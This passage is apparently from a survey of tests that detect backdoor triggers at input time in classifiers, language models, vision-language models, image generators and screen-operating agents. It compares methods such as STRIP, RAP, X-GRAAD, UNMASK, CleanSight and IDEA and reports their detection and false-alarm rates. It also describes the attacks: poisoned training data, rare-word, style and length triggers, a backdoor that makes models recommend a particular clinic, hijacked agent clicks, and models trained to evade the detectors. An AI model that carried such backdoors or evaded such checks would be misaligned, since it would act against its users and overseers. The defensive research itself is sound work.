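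| Test | Trigger | Largest class 2 times the others | Largest class 100 times the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Patch | 90.2%, 18.9% | 49.5%, 22.4% |
| STRIP | Warp | 10.5%, 33.2% | 7.9%, 16.2% |
| SCALE-UP | Patch | 95.8%, 44.0% | 90.7%, 45.3% |
| SCALE-UP | Warp | 85.4%, 21.1% | 50.1%, 24.6% |
| IBD-PSC | Patch | 95.3%, 6.8% | 85.4%, 12.0% |
| IBD-PSC | Warp | 88.5%, 12.1% | 63.4%, 20.3% |

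SCALE-UP caught nearly all the patches, but it also flagged almost half the clean images. IBD-PSC did much better, though its lowest false-alarm rate here, 6.8%, would still be high for a deployed system. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline on very unbalanced data to the largest class dominating the statistics used to set the thresholds. Many real datasets are unbalanced in this way, for example with far more healthy patients than sick ones.

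Outside image classification, the tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the trigger. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied SCALE-UP to a speaker-recognition model by making recordings louder, and SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.50 for all seven attacks. The model first adjusts every recording to a standard level, which cancels the change. On another speech model without this step, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.98.

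TeCo's average AUROC on the speaker-recognition model was 0.23, far below chance, so it usually rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues explain that the corruptions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers. That fits how TeCo computes its score, because a trigger that still works under nearly every corruption produces a low standard deviation.

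*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP and TeCo to segmentation models, which label each pixel rather than the whole image, and found both ineffective.

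## Text and audio: replacing, removing and weighing words

Blending works on images because the average of two pixel values is another valid pixel value. Words can't be averaged this way because a model looks each one up by its number in a vocabulary. If "film" is number 2,143 and "dull" is number 10,634, the number halfway between them belongs to an unrelated word or to none. STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio), the 2019 follow-up to STRIP by Gao and colleagues, therefore replaces words instead of blending them.

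### STRIP-ViTA

For each text under test, STRIP-ViTA makes 100 copies and replaces 70% of the words in each, at random positions. The new words are those with the highest TF-IDF in other clean texts. TF-IDF is a score that favours words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, such as "mortgage" rather than "the". As in STRIP, the model then classifies every copy, and a low average entropy raises an alarm.

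Replacing a word removes it entirely, whereas blending an image leaves a faint version of the whole trigger. This mattered little in the main tests because the triggers were long, with seven words scattered through 100-word film reviews and ten through 150-word consumer complaints. When 70% of the words are replaced, only about 8 in 100 copies of a review lose all seven trigger words.

The film reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so half of the replacement words come from reviews of the same class as the input. A clean positive review filled with words from other positive reviews stays clearly positive, and its entropy is as low as that of a triggered review. When Gao and colleagues took replacements only from the opposite class, the miss rate fell from 10.3% to 2.05% at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

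Audio is simpler than text because recordings are series of numbers that can be added to give the sound of both playing at once. STRIP-ViTA therefore mixes clips much as STRIP blends images. The test task was to recognise spoken digits in one-second clips, and the trigger was a noise that resembled background sound.

| Task | Network | Misses at 5% false alarms | At 3% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
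| Film reviews | LSTM | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints | LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints | 1D convolutional | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits | 1D convolutional | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Spoken digits | 2D convolutional | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% |

(An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word. Transformers have since largely replaced it.)

The paper's abstract gives flattering average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at 3% false alarms. The three text results average 1.9%, and the average is 1.1% only without the LSTM trained on complaints. The audio figure comes from one of the two networks, after Gao and colleagues had excluded triggered clips that failed to fool it. They also set the false-alarm rates on the same clean inputs they used for testing, so the rates on new inputs could differ.

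At 1% false alarms, STRIP-ViTA missed between 6% and 20% of triggered inputs in text and audio, but none in the main image tests.

### Triggers of a single word

One odd word can be enough to trigger a backdoor, so an attacker has little reason to insert seven. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted one-word triggers in BERT, a transformer then widely used to classify text. The triggers dominated the prediction, as image triggers do. When the researchers inserted the trigger "cf" into strings of random words, the model classified 99.56% of them as positive reviews.

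The paper that introduced RAP compared STRIP with two tests designed for text, ONION and RAP. ONION removes words that make a text less natural. It deletes each word whose removal sharply lowers perplexity, a measure of how badly a separate language model predicts the text. RAP inserts an extra word. The defender takes a rare word and adjusts its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, until adding the word to a clean text noticeably lowers the probability of a chosen class. If adding it to an input hardly changes that probability, RAP flags the input.

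The table gives miss rates for thresholds set to a 1% false-alarm rate. The measured false-alarm rates were between 0.7% and 1.6%. In each cell, the first figure is for a one-word trigger and the second for a whole sentence:

| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.9%, 27.8% | 7.7%, 99.2% | 0.2%, 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 31.4%, 31.0% | 3.5%, 99.5% | 0.0%, 0.1% |
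| Amazon reviews | 5.1%, 1.4% | 4.8%, 100% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Twitter, offensive posts | 10.8%, 29.9% | 52.2%, 93.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Jigsaw, offensive comments | 72.8%, 82.8% | 27.7%, 98.7% | 0.0%, 0.1% |

Yang and colleagues attribute STRIP's misses to its replacement step. If STRIP replaces 70% of the words, a one-word trigger disappears from about 70 of 100 copies, and the model treats those copies like clean text. Replacing fewer words would preserve the trigger more often but also disturb clean texts less. The best proportion also depends on text length, so no single setting suits every task.

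RAP avoids this problem because it leaves the original words in place, and it needs only two runs of the model per input. But the defender must decide in advance which class to protect. RAP also did much worse in later tests by other researchers. In 23 of 27 settings, more than 90% of attacks still succeeded.

STRIP's assumption can be backwards for text. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used STRIP's entropy to tell backdoored add-ons for a language model from clean ones and reports an AUROC of 0.0, meaning that every clean add-on looked more suspicious than every backdoored one. The clean versions kept predicting the most common class whatever text was added, while the backdoored versions' predictions varied because the trigger and the added text had competing effects. This was a small preliminary test of whole models, not of single inputs, but it suggests that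 a defender should check which way the entropy moves before relying on it.

### Giving each word a score

The most direct way to score words is to delete them one at a time. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, define the saliency of word tᵢ in text x for class c as

S(tᵢ, x, c) = f(x)[c] − f(x without tᵢ)[c]

where f(x)[c] is the model's raw score for class c. A high value means that the word pushes the model towards c.

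X-GRAAD, which Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) introduced in *Unmasking Backdoors*, needs no deletions. It combines the attention each word receives with the gradient of the prediction. Let āⱼₖ be the attention that word j pays to word k, averaged over all layers and all attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention in each layer). The total attention that word k receives is

A(k) = Σⱼ āⱼₖ

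Let G(k) be the length of the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the embedding of word k. The score of the word is then

score(k) = (A(k) − Ā) · G(k) / Ḡ

where Ā and Ḡ are the averages over all words in the text. The score of the whole text is the highest score of any word. Each word has a total of 1 to distribute, so Ā is always 1, and a word that gets less than its share of attention has a negative score however large its gradient.

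Suppose the attacker's target class is "negative" and the input is "a warm funny tq film", with the trigger "tq". With invented values, the two methods might give:

| Word | Change in "negative" score from deletion, S | Attention received, A | Gradient relative to average, G/Ḡ | X-GRAAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
| warm | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| funny | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
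| tq | 7.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.12 |
| film | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Both methods single out "tq". "Warm" and "funny" have negative values of S because they count against the label "negative".

### X-GRAAD: misspelling the suspicious word

X-GRAAD compares the text's score with a threshold derived from clean texts. If the score exceeds the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious word (for example, changing "tq" to "txq") and classifies the text again. Like Februus, it is designed to repair the input instead of rejecting it.

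Das and his co-authors tested X-GRAAD on film reviews and news headlines against three attacks that use rare words such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers. On BERT, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. On two smaller variants of BERT, the highest rates were 9.0% (DistilBERT) and 20.1% (ALBERT). X-GRAAD worked less well on two other transformers, with rates of up to 26.9% on RoBERTa and 48.5% on DeBERTa. For the same attack and dataset that produced the 48.5% rate on DeBERTa, the rate with ONION was only 3.9%.

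Using a trigger of several words did not help the attacker much. When the trigger was the phrase "a crimson echo", X-GRAAD reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5.8%. The model had learned to rely mainly on "crimson", so X-GRAAD still only had to find one word.

The paper reports attack success and accuracy after the defence, but not a detection rate or a measured false-alarm rate. The threshold gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. For most models, Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, which should flag about 5% of clean texts. For ALBERT, whose scores for clean and triggered texts are closer together, they used the 65th percentile, which flags about 35% of clean texts.

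A false alarm does less harm here than in a test that rejects the input, because a review with one misspelled word often keeps its label. In the tests with trigger phrases on BERT, accuracy on clean text fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. The loss can be larger, as in one test on ALBERT, where accuracy was 81.5% with X-GRAAD and 91% to 92% with the other defences.

### SCOUT: looking for trigger words in the training data

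SCOUT uses deletion scores before the model goes into service, although the same formula could score words in a live input. The defender trains a temporary model on part of the suspect data and averages S for each word over all training texts in the target class that contain it. SCOUT treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers, removes the target-class texts that contain them, and trains the final model on the rest.

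Averaging helps because a trigger has a strong effect in every text, while most ordinary words matter only in some. But the procedure requires a target class, which a defender would not normally know, so they might have to try each class in turn.

Afane and colleagues tested four standard kinds of trigger on three datasets and two small transformers. These are the averages over the six combinations:

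| Trigger | Attack success without defence | With SCOUT | Clean accuracy without defence | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 96.9% | 12.0% | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.6% | 11.9% | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| Sentence structure | 76.9% | 32.9% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Writing style | 97.4% | 49.3% | 91.9% | 91.4% |

They also designed triggers that fit the surrounding text, such as "fever" in descriptions of medical symptoms. SCOUT reduced the success rate of the "fever" attack from between 69% and 96% to between 25% and 31%. ONION looks for odd words, so it is unlikely to catch such a trigger, and it left the success rate between 51% and 73%.

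Afane and colleagues do not report how many clean texts SCOUT removed. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the removals did little harm overall, but a classifier can lose many training texts without becoming much less accurate.

### Clean words that decide the prediction

In the review "The acting was awful", a good classifier should rely almost entirely on "awful". Deleting that word would change the prediction, and its gradient and attention may both be high. If it receives twice the average attention and its gradient is 2.5 times the average, its X-GRAAD score is (2 − 1) · 2.5 = 2.5, and a detector with a threshold of 2 would flag this clean review.

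In an example from Lyu's (2025) dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, "brilliant" contributed most to the prediction for a clean film review. After Lyu added the trigger word "entirely", that word contributed most instead. Both versions had one dominant word, and its dominance did not show which version was clean.

Setting the threshold on clean texts limits the number of such false alarms, but the remaining ones probably fall mostly on short, blunt texts whose meaning depends on one word. In a filter for offensive posts, these would often be the posts that most need to be classified correctly.

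ONION has a related problem, although it looks for unusual words rather than influential ones. Swear words are often rare enough to count as unusual. Yang and colleagues found that ONION deleted swear words from offensive posts along with the trigger. The model therefore still classified the posts as inoffensive, and the attack succeeded. This explains why ONION missed far more one-word triggers on these posts than on product reviews.

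SCOUT's averaging does not solve the problem either. "Awful" pushes towards "negative" in nearly every review that contains it, so its average is high too. SCOUT also always selects the top few percent of words, even if the data contains no backdoor.

One remedy would be to copy SentiNet and insert the suspicious word into other texts. "Awful" should make an enthusiastic review somewhat less positive, while "cf" made the model classify even random words as a positive review. This would require many more runs of the model, and a very strong clean word might still change the label of a short text.

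### Style, grammar and length as triggers

Some triggers don't depend on any one suspicious word. The structural trigger in the SCOUT tests rewrites each text to open with a subordinate clause, as in "When the music starts, the film improves." The words are all ordinary, and the model has learned their arrangement. The style trigger rewrites texts in the style of the Bible. This may add several archaic words, but each is only one of many clues.

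Deleting single words works badly on such triggers because the model can still recognise the style from the words that remain. If a text contains "thou", "hath", "unto" and "behold", any three of them may be enough, so deleting one hardly changes the score. Each word then looks unimportant, even though together they decide the prediction. This fits SCOUT's results, where about half of the style attacks still succeeded. STRIP did worse on the same six combinations, with 59% of attacks still succeeding on average, probably because replacing words destroys a style as easily as it destroys ordinary meaning.

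The length of the input can also be a trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes language models that misbehave once the input exceeds a certain number of words or word pieces. In a model with an ordinary word trigger, a gradient-based saliency map clearly highlighted the trigger word, "cf". In a model with a length trigger, the map highlighted a broad region around and after the point where the text passed the limit, but no particular word. Deleting one word from a text well above the limit would not disable the trigger.

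### From classifiers to models that write text

All these tests were built for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A model that writes text has no single target label whose score a defender could track, and a word in the prompt may affect only a few words of the answer.

SCOUT tests its method on seven small language models, with up to about a billion parameters, trained to answer medical questions. The backdoor made them recommend a particular clinic whenever a patient mentioned eyesight. After SCOUT filtered the training data, the attack succeeded in 0% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. The paper gives no measure of false alarms or of the quality of ordinary answers.

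The strongest results come from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, predicting all the blanks at once. Their test, UNMASK, hides each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's first predictions for the answer change. It averages the change over only the five most affected positions, because averaging over a long answer could hide an effect on a short malicious command.

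Influence alone was not enough. With one of the backdoors, it gave an AUROC of 0.503, no better than chance, because answers also depend heavily on legitimate words in the prompt. UNMASK therefore multiplies the influence of each word by a second factor:

m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability that the model assigns to the word given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is hidden. If "awful" has c = 0.03 and m = 0.0001, the factor is about 0.003. If "tq" has c = 0.000001 and m = 0.00001, the factor is about 0.91. The context makes "awful" more likely but not "tq", so with an equal influence of 4, "awful" scores 0.01 and "tq" scores 3.6.

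On 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An adapted version of STRIP detected at most 7%. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold with clean prompts from models without a backdoor, UNMASK flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of other clean prompts. It also caught ordinary words used as triggers, including "please", though only at the start of the prompt. A prompt whose meaning depends on an unexpected name or technical term could still cause a false alarm, because such a word is influential and hard to predict.

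UNMASK does not transfer directly to most chatbots. They predict each word only from the words before it, so they cannot readily estimate how well a word in the middle of a prompt fits what comes after. The triggers were also limited to words and short phrases, and Wang and colleagues note that triggers based on style or syntax evade tests that inspect one word at a time.

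## Models that combine images and text: attention, masking and altered questions

STRIP measures the entropy of a fixed list of probabilities, one for each class. A vision-language model, which describes pictures or answers questions about them, has no such list for its whole answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes new probabilities over its entire vocabulary for each. It can also word the same answer in many ways, so different wording doesn't always mean the answer has changed. An image generator outputs only pixels, so STRIP has no probabilities to measure.

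The attacker also has more choice of target, which may be a fixed sentence, a phrase inserted into an otherwise accurate caption, or one altered object in a picture. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) applied STRIP to a captioning model, and the attack's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 88.5%.

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into tokens, an adapter converts these into inputs for the language model, and the language model processes them together with the question. CleanSight and Trap on Text deal with backdoors that enter when someone fine-tunes the model on poisoned data, and BackdoorIDS with those in the vision encoder.

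### CleanSight: attention that moves from the question to the image

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that distorting the image did little to stop these backdoors. But making the language model spread its attention evenly over all image tokens disabled the backdoor, even with the trigger's pixels intact.

In the middle layers of a vision-language model, image tokens normally receive much less attention than the question. With a triggered image, this reversed, and the extra attention went to the tokens where the trigger was. CleanSight therefore computes a ratio for each attention head:

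s = (attention to image tokens) / (attention to question tokens)

It measures the attention paid by the most recent token, in three consecutive middle layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, these are layers 10 to 12, which have 32 heads each, so every input gets 96 ratios. The defender computes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each ratio on clean inputs. The score of a new input is its distance from those means:

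d = √( Σᵢ ((sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Suppose there are only three heads, with clean means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1. An input with ratios of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 is 6, 1 and 6 standard deviations above the means, so its score is √73, or about 8.5. If the threshold is 4, CleanSight flags the input. Because the formula squares the differences, an input with unusually little attention on the image can also be flagged.

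After raising an alarm, CleanSight hides every image token that receives more than a set amount of attention from any head, and the model completes its answer without them. The choice of tokens matters, since almost every attack still succeeded when Zhang and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens at random.

They tested six attacks on LLaVA, using two question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets. The triggers included patches, a full-image blend, sample-specific noise and a warp. For the warp, they left out the randomly warped training images that make this trigger harder to expose. CleanSight reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to at most 4.74% in every case. ZIP, a method that blurs the image and restores it with another model, worked well only against the warp.

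The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of 200 clean inputs, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. These are the measured detection and false-alarm rates on one question-answering dataset, for models fine-tuned with different shares of poisoned data:

| Share of data poisoned | Patch | Full-image blend | Sample-specific noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 5% | 100%, 2% |
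| 10% | 100%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 100%, 1% |
| 1% | 100%, 4% | 97%, 1% | 97%, 7% |

The false-alarm rate averaged about 3% rather than 1%, probably because the same 200 inputs were used to set the threshold and to compute the means and standard deviations, so they lie closer to those means than new inputs do. With only 10 clean inputs, the rate was just under 20%.

A false alarm makes the answer worse but does not block it. When Zhang and colleagues removed high-attention tokens from every input, scores on clean questions fell by 9 to 14 points out of 100. With detection switched on, LLaVA's scores fell only slightly. Those of Qwen2-VL, another open model, fell by 2 to 6 points, which may mean it had more false alarms. On its successor Qwen3-VL, tested in four sizes up to 32 billion parameters, CleanSight stopped every attack and lowered scores by at most 2.6 points.

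The paper gives no running times. The extra arithmetic is small because the model computes attention anyway. But fast implementations often don't store the attention weights, so a defender who needs them may lose some speed.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to evade the test by penalising high ratios, high scores or uneven attention to the image. CleanSight still detected 92% to 100% of triggered inputs, with false-alarm rates of up to 8%, and at most 7.4% of attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues argue that a trigger has to attract attention to work. However, their attacker could change only the adapter or a small set of add-on weights. They assume that the defender compares everything else with the official release, but this comparison can't reveal a backdoor that is already in the release.

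### Trap on Text: asking a meaningless question

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, observed the same shift of attention towards the image. They used a test called Trap on Text to look for the effect of this shift on the model's answer. If the trigger determines the answer, the answer should hardly depend on the question.

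The test replaces every token of the question with a random one from the vocabulary, keeps the image, and runs the model again. It first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of some minimum length. If they don't, the input passes. If they do, the test compares the model's confidence in the two answers. For an answer a with T tokens, it averages the entropy Hₜ of the probabilities at each step:

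H(a) = (1/T) · Σₜ Hₜ

It raises an alarm if the difference between the two averages is below a threshold.

For example, suppose someone asks whether a car may cross a junction, and the photograph contains a trigger that makes the model refuse to answer. When the question is replaced with gibberish, the model refuses in the same words, and the average entropy rises only from 0.05 to 0.08. Because the wording is repeated and the rise is below the threshold of 0.5, the input raises an alarm. Without the trigger, the model might answer the original question by saying that the light is red, and respond to the gibberish with an uncertain description of the street. The input would then pass because the two answers share no phrase. Even if they shared one, the input would still pass if the entropy rose by, say, 2.

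Rong and colleagues tested patches and full-image blends on LLaVA and InternVL2.5-8B, using two sets of questions about pictures and diagrams. The attack success rate fell from between 91% and 100% to at most 0.30%, while accuracy on clean questions fell by at most 0.01 percentage points. That would mean almost no false alarms if rejected questions counted as wrong answers, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did, and it gives no false-alarm rate. It also doesn't give the threshold. Rong and colleagues say the test needs no clean reference data, but a defender would presumably need some clean questions to set a threshold.

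Having the model answer twice roughly doubles the computation. The test needs the probability of each token, which not every online service provides, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

Trap on Text also assumes that a clean model's output normally depends on the question. This may not hold for captioning, where the instruction is always something like "describe this image" and a clean model might give much the same description when the instruction is gibberish. The published tests cover only question answering. IDEA, a test for agents that operate a computer, also changes the instruction and relies on the same assumption.

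An attacker could vary the target answer so that no phrase repeats. When Rong and colleagues used several paraphrases of the same refusal, the attack's success rate with the test in place rose to about 4%. Refusals tend to share phrases such as "this question", so answers with no words in common would be a harder case.

They also tried a trigger that combined a pattern in the image with the word "banana" in the question. The attack's success rate still fell from 32.0% to 4.46% for patches and from 21.8% to 0.69% for blends, although the test should miss this trigger because randomising the question removes "banana" and should leave the backdoor inactive. Perhaps the model had learned to respond to the image pattern alone. The low success rates without any defence also suggest that it had not learned the combination well.

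### BackdoorIDS: masking the image piece by piece

Many developers build on a vision encoder that someone else trained. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, and a backdoored encoder gives triggered images embeddings close to that of the attacker's target. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs only the encoder and the image under test, with no text or calibration set.

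BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and masks the squares one by one in random order until three quarters are masked, computing an embedding at each step. The embedding of a clean image should drift gradually as details disappear, while that of a triggered image should stay almost still until the mask covers enough of the trigger to stop it working, then jump. At that point, the encoder's attention also shifts from the trigger to the rest of the image.

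To find the jump, BackdoorIDS measures the distance between embeddings u and v as

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

It averages this distance over all pairs among the first five embeddings and multiplies the average by 5 for small networks or 50 for large pretrained ones. The result is the radius for DBSCAN, a clustering method that puts points in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them. It raises an alarm if DBSCAN finds more than one cluster.

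Each image has its own clustering radius, based on the average distance between its first five embeddings. If that distance is 0.002 for a clean image, a factor of 50 gives a radius of 0.1. Later steps of 0.03 are well within this radius, so all the embeddings form one cluster. If the distance is only 0.0001 for a triggered image, the radius is 0.005, and a jump of 0.4 splits the embeddings into two clusters.

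The table compares BackdoorIDS with PatchProcessing, an older test that drops and shuffles pieces of the image and checks whether the label changes. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate:

| Encoder | Trigger | PatchProcessing | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | White patch | 84.3%, 22.7% | 95.8%, 17.4% |
| ResNet-34 | White patch | 74.7%, 25.1% | 82.8%, 19.2% |
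| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Optimised patch | 63.1%, 31.8% | 93.1%, 28.4% |
| CLIP, transformer | Optimised patch | 83.0%, 26.8% | 95.8%, 25.8% |
| LLaVA's encoder | Optimised full-image blend | 41.0%, 27.5% | 97.0%, 23.8% |

At these false-alarm rates, which Huang and colleagues describe as low, the test rejects between a sixth and more than a quarter of clean images. When those rejections are counted as errors, accuracy with the CLIP transformer falls from 61.4% to 46.9%. A coarser 8-by-8 grid reduced false alarms on this model to 6.7%, but detection also fell to 86.4%. A larger constant has a similar effect. But choosing either setting well requires knowing how clean images behave, so the test again needs a calibration set.

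The misses on ResNet-34 look less serious, since only 49% of the missed images activated the backdoor. But strong JPEG compression made the test useless on the CLIP transformer.

An image takes between 0.03 and 0.22 seconds on the four classifiers. On LLaVA it takes 3.2 seconds, in addition to the 9.9 seconds the model takes to answer.

### Triggers in the text

The three tests need different things from the model and the task:

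| Test | What the defender must read | Clean examples | Condition on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSight | Attention weights | About 200 | The trigger draws attention to the image |
| Trap on Text | Answers and token probabilities | Some, to set the threshold | The question normally affects the answer |
| BackdoorIDS | The encoder's embeddings | None | Masking disables the trigger before it ruins the picture |

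All three methods look for a trigger in the image. If the trigger is in the question instead, Trap on Text erases it along with the rest of the question, and BackdoorIDS does not examine it. CleanSight might detect an unusual ratio, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) examines backdoors that an attacker builds into a model's architecture and activates with text triggers. Its detector learns how the model's internal state changes during the processing of clean inputs, then flags inputs that deviate from this pattern. On BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs with a false-alarm rate of 9.93%. On Qwen3-VL, where the backdoor affected refusals, it caught all 500 triggered prompts, with false alarms on 2.6% of prompts without the trigger. It also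 identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500 cases. The word was "image" or "images", which would not look suspicious in a question about a picture.

### Image generators: when the trigger changes only part of the picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often 50, guided by a prompt. A backdoor may make the model draw the same cat whatever the prompt describes. Other backdoors may change only the style, a corner of the picture or one object.

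*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts STRIP's idea to these models. It makes several copies of a prompt, adds a different random phrase such as "Iron Man" to each, and generates a picture from every copy. A pretrained encoder such as CLIP turns the pictures into embeddings, and UFID flags the prompt if the embeddings are too similar on average. To set the threshold, UFID compares each picture from a set of 20 clean prompts with the others and takes the highest average similarity.

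On Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, UFID's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Guan and colleagues report precision (the share of alarms that are correct) but not false-alarm rates. Their figures imply false-alarm rates of roughly 8% to 28% with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

UFID relies on trigger dominance, which some backdoors in image generators lack. One attack makes the model draw a bicycle when the prompt contains both an invisible character and the word "motorbike". The rest of the prompt still determines the setting, such as a beach or a city, so the pictures vary as much as clean ones and UFID could not tell them apart. Guan and colleagues added a second score that measures how well the picture matches the prompt, since a bicycle is a poor match for "motorbike". This gave an AUROC of 0.94 on a small set of prompts, but it works only if the attacker's change contradicts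 the prompt.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, looked for the same failure inside the model. They masked an ordinary word in triggered prompts and measured how much the neurons' activity changed. It hardly changed with two backdoors, as trigger dominance predicts, but changed noticeably with two others that alter only part of the picture. Masking the trigger had a larger effect in all four cases, especially in the first few steps of generation.

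Their test, NaviT2I, masks each word in turn, apart from very common ones such as "the", and runs only the first step. For word k, it computes

Vₖ = δₖ / Dₖ

where δₖ is the change in the neurons' outputs, averaged within each layer and summed over the layers, and Dₖ is the change in the prompt's embedding. Dividing by Dₖ allows for the fact that some words matter more to the meaning. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the mean of the values below the 75th percentile.

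Suppose five ordinary words have values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a trigger has a value of 6.0. The 75th percentile is about 1.18, the mean of the four values below it is 0.95, and the score is 6.0 / 0.95, or about 6.3. Without the trigger, the same calculation gives 1.2 / 0.9, or about 1.3.

NaviT2I therefore needs one word to stand out, but the trigger does not have to control the whole picture. These are AUROC figures for some of the backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

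| What the backdoor changes | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, two-token trigger | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Style | 0.691 | 0.998 |
| Part of the picture, invisible character as trigger | 0.476 | 0.970 |
| Part of the picture, sentence as trigger | 0.624 | 0.897 |
| One object, "beautiful cat" as trigger | 0.427 | 0.855 |

NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt and UFID 33 seconds, because UFID generates four complete pictures.

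The threshold is the mean of the clean scores plus 1.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this flags about 11.5% of clean prompts. For "beautiful cat", the test classified 71.7% of prompts correctly, half of them triggered. With a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, that would mean it caught only about 55% of the triggered ones. (The paper also uses the abbreviation FAR, but for the share of clean prompts that set off the backdoor by accident, a property of the attack.)

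Newer attacks are harder for NaviT2I to detect. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported AUROCs from 0.804 to 0.969, with the lowest on an attack published in 2026. UFID scored between 0.519 and 0.714. The paper's own detector, NDDL, learns from clean prompts how attention, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise normally change from one step to the next. It flags prompts for which its predictions are far off, and scored at least 0.97 on all five attacks. It worked best in the middle of image generation, so a defender can't stop after the first step, as they can with NaviT2I.

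On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer to remove noise, NDDL scored 0.927, NaviT2I 0.825 and UFID 0.401. Zhai and colleagues had also found UFID close to chance on this model, even against a backdoor that replaces the whole picture. They attributed the result to the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

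## IDEA: auditing each step of an agent that operates a screen

Some vision-language models operate a phone or computer as agents. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as "Open the shopping cart", and returns an action, usually a click at certain coordinates. A backdoor is more dangerous here than in a captioning model because the agent acts on its output. A hijacked click could approve a payment or open a malicious advertisement.

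*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted such a backdoor while teaching models to find the screen element that matches a description. It put a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise at a random place on 10% of the training screenshots and changed the correct answer to the patch's position. The models then clicked on the patch about 94% of the time, whatever the description, and were about as accurate as before on clean screenshots. The backdoor survived further training on clean data. An attacker could hide the patch in a product picture or a profile photo. *AgentRAE* (2026) uses phone notifications to put the trigger on the victim's screen.

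Checking whether an action looks sensible may not be enough. *AdapAction* (2026) describes a backdoor that chooses a malicious action to suit the current screen and instruction. A language model that judged whether actions were safe and matched the instruction caught nearly all backdoors with a fixed action, but consistently missed this one.

In *IDEA* (Intent-Dominance Evidence Audit), Kou, Hou and colleagues test what drives an agent's action. Normally the instruction should determine where the agent clicks. If a trigger controls the click, changing the instruction should affect it less than usual, or hiding some part of the screen should affect it more. IDEA checks for both signs before the agent acts. It needs the model's weights and a set of clean steps, but no examples of triggers.

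### What moves the decision

IDEA examines the internal state from which the model produces its action. In the model that Kou and colleagues used most, this state is a list of 2,048 numbers. A quick check first measures how unusual the state is:

s₀ = √( (h₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h₀ − μ) )

Here h₀ is the state for the step under test and μ is the average state over clean steps. Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean states, which describes how much each number in the state varies and how the numbers vary together. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is large when h₀ differs from μ by an amount that clean states rarely reach in the same direction. CleanSight calculates its score the same way, except that it ignores how its ratios vary together.

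About 5% of clean steps exceed the cut-off and go on to a fuller audit. IDEA lets all other steps through.

The audit begins by replacing the instruction with up to four others that name different elements on the same screen. "Open the shopping cart" might become "Open the search bar". IDEA then measures how far the state moves:

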